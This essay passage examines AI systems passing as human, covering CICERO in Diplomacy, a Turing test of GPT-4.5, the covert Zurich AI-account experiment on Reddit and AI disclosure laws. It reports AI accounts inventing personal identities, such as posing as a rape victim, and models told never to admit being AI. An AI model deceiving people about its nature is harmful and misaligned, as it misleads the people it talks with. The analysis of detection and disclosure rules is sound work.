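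Bakhtin and colleagues warn that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards an objective, which could mean teaching them a skill or defrauding them. They want more research into safeguards before anyone uses such technology in the real world. These safeguards include ways to detect model-written text and rules requiring bots to disclose themselves in commercial or political settings. The team did not break the rule it recommended, because a league game is neither commercial nor political, but its experiment showed why someone might want a broader rule.

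### Newer models under questioning

CICERO's developers reportedly expected it to fail a Turing test if people could question it. Newer language models have done much better. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes a test with 284 participants, some students and the rest recruited online. In each game, an interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, knowing that one of them was an AI. After five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was human, so guessing would be right half the time.

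The most successful system was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Interrogators chose it as the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73%. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 reached 36% and Llama 3.1 reached 38%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people in 23% of games, so the interrogators were not just guessing.

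Jones and Bergen's test of GPT-4.5 is much stronger evidence of passing than CICERO's league record, because every interrogator knew that one of their two conversation partners was a machine, could ask anything, and had to decide which one it was. But the median game in that test had eight messages, compared with about 49 between CICERO and each opponent in a league game, and GPT-4.5 only had to seem human. CICERO also had to plan moves, remember promises and keep its messages consistent with a board that everyone could see. Jones and Bergen's results don't show how long GPT-4.5 could have kept up its persona while doing the same.

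The interrogators' methods help explain why Diplomacy players might miss a bot. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked directly whether the other party was human in 19%. They were most accurate when they said something strange or tried a trick such as telling the system to ignore its instructions, but few did either, and a Diplomacy player with five minutes to negotiate a turn has even less reason to try.

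Jones and Bergen also found that neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models consistently made people better at spotting the AI. This is some evidence against the idea that CICERO went undetected mainly because it played before ChatGPT was released. But experience might help people spot a weak system like CICERO even if it doesn't help them spot GPT-4.5.

### The Reddit experiment

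The closest comparison outside games is a covert experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted replies there from AI accounts without disclosing that they were AI.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, reports that the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts, a language model picked the best, and an account published it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content. In one version of the experiment, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history. These tailored replies earned deltas 18% of the time,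 compared with 3% for human comments. This is evidence that the replies were persuasive, but not that posters thought a person had written them.

Like Meta, the Zurich team treated the fact that nobody voiced suspicion as evidence that people had not recognised the AI. The team wrote in its summary that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

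The silence on Reddit is hard to interpret for different reasons. When the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in an April 2025 post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they had to reassure users that Rule 3 of the forum would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. This suggests that accusing someone of being a bot would normally have risked breaking the rule. The moderators also listed 13 accounts that were still active and said Reddit had already removed the others for violating its terms of service. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 34 accounts in total, so Reddit had removed about 20. The moderators don't explain how Reddit identified those accounts, and it may have been by their behaviour rather than their writing, but a platform can detect an account that its readers don't suspect.

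| Test | Covert or announced | Size | How people could identify the AI | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO's 2022 league | Covert | 40 games, 82 opponents | Mention it in chat | No voiced suspicion during games |
| Wongkamjan and colleagues | Announced | 24 games, 69 human seats | Label each opponent | Final F1 score of 0.81, which is hard to interpret |
| Jones and Bergen | Announced | 1,023 games, 284 participants | Choose the human from a pair | GPT-4.5 with a persona chosen in 73% of its games |
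| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Covert | 1,061 posts | Raise it on the forum | No concerns raised by users |

CICERO is known to have made one false claim to be human, but such claims were far more common on Reddit. After the Reddit comments were released, Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label 1,532 of them, and it classed 42.9% as claiming a personal identity, such as a profession, nationality or experience. The moderators' examples include accounts that posed as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. A planned prompt from the Zurich team, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, ruled out deception and lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and share its past experiences. CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend, by contrast, was probably an accidental result of imitating people.

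The Zurich team defended its secrecy much as Meta had, telling the moderators that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. But Meta's conduct was easier to defend in other respects. webDiplomacy supported AI research and gave CICERO access to the site, while r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI and its moderators would have refused permission. The Reddit accounts also drew on personal information and discussed subjects much more painful than anything in a game of Diplomacy. The university formally warned the lead researcher but maintained that the risks were minimal and the findings worth publishing.

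Studies of online discussion don't always need secrecy. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot broadened the range of arguments even when people knew it was an AI. They measured the variety of arguments, not whether anyone changed their mind, so their result doesn't prove that the Zurich experiment would have worked with disclosure.

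Researchers can also compare labelled and unlabelled accounts. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), the same automated procedure gave awards to Reddit users through accounts that presented themselves either as bots or as people. This design can measure how much a label changes people's behaviour. Meta could not measure this because it never ran CICERO's league games with a label. The Reddit experiment still involved deception without prior consent. Meta had contacted its participants individually afterwards, but the Reddit researchers considered this unworkable and planned to explain the experiment in a public post.

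### What disclosure laws add

If people can't reliably recognise an AI system, a disclosure law can make its operator responsible for telling them. California's bot law, passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019, does this only for bots used to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. It prohibits misleading someone in California about such a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

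CICERO's league games would fall outside that law. Meta didn't tell the players that CICERO was a bot, but it wasn't trying to sell them anything or influence how they voted in an election. Even the girlfriend message would probably be lawful. Most of the Reddit comments would also fall outside the law, since changing someone's opinion about teachers' pay, one of the Zurich team's examples, isn't the same as influencing an election.

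Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. The duty applies whether or not the system has a commercial or political purpose or is intended to deceive, so it would cover a company that offered an undisclosed Diplomacy bot to the public in the EU today. Telling players after the last game would be too late, and a general notice that some game modes include bots would probably not be clear enough.

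The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Meta could have argued that CICERO qualified, and the Zurich researchers could have tried the same argument, though their accounts relied on commercial models. Article 50 could not have applied to either project at the time, because its starting date was 2 August 2026. But the exemption means that even now, under this law, a player might have a right to know about a commercial bot but not about a research team's.

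Telling people at the start also matters because many won't ask. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by UK government researchers, gave 784 people imaginary conversations and asked what they would say to find out whether the other party was an AI. Only 31% of their responses asked directly. People were less direct in dating scenarios, probably because the question could offend a real match. A Diplomacy player has a similar reason not to ask an ally. If suspicious players in CICERO's league had been equally likely to speak up, the chance of three of them all keeping quiet would have been about one in three.

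Asking directly doesn't guarantee an honest answer either. The 17 text models in *RealityTest* disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time. Adding an instruction never to admit it cut the best performers' disclosure rates to between 3% and 27%. An operator can therefore prevent most disclosure with one sentence, which is a good reason to place the legal duty on companies rather than rely on how models behave by default.

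Disclosure rules only work if operators obey them. The Zurich researchers knew that r/changemyview banned undisclosed AI and went ahead anyway, and a fraudster has even less reason to comply. *AI Deception* therefore recommends other safeguards as well, such as hidden statistical patterns in AI-written text, searchable databases of a model's past outputs, and digital signatures that verify human work. Hidden patterns would be hard to detect in messages as short as CICERO's. A database would work better for these messages, but only if a player was already suspicious enough to check it.
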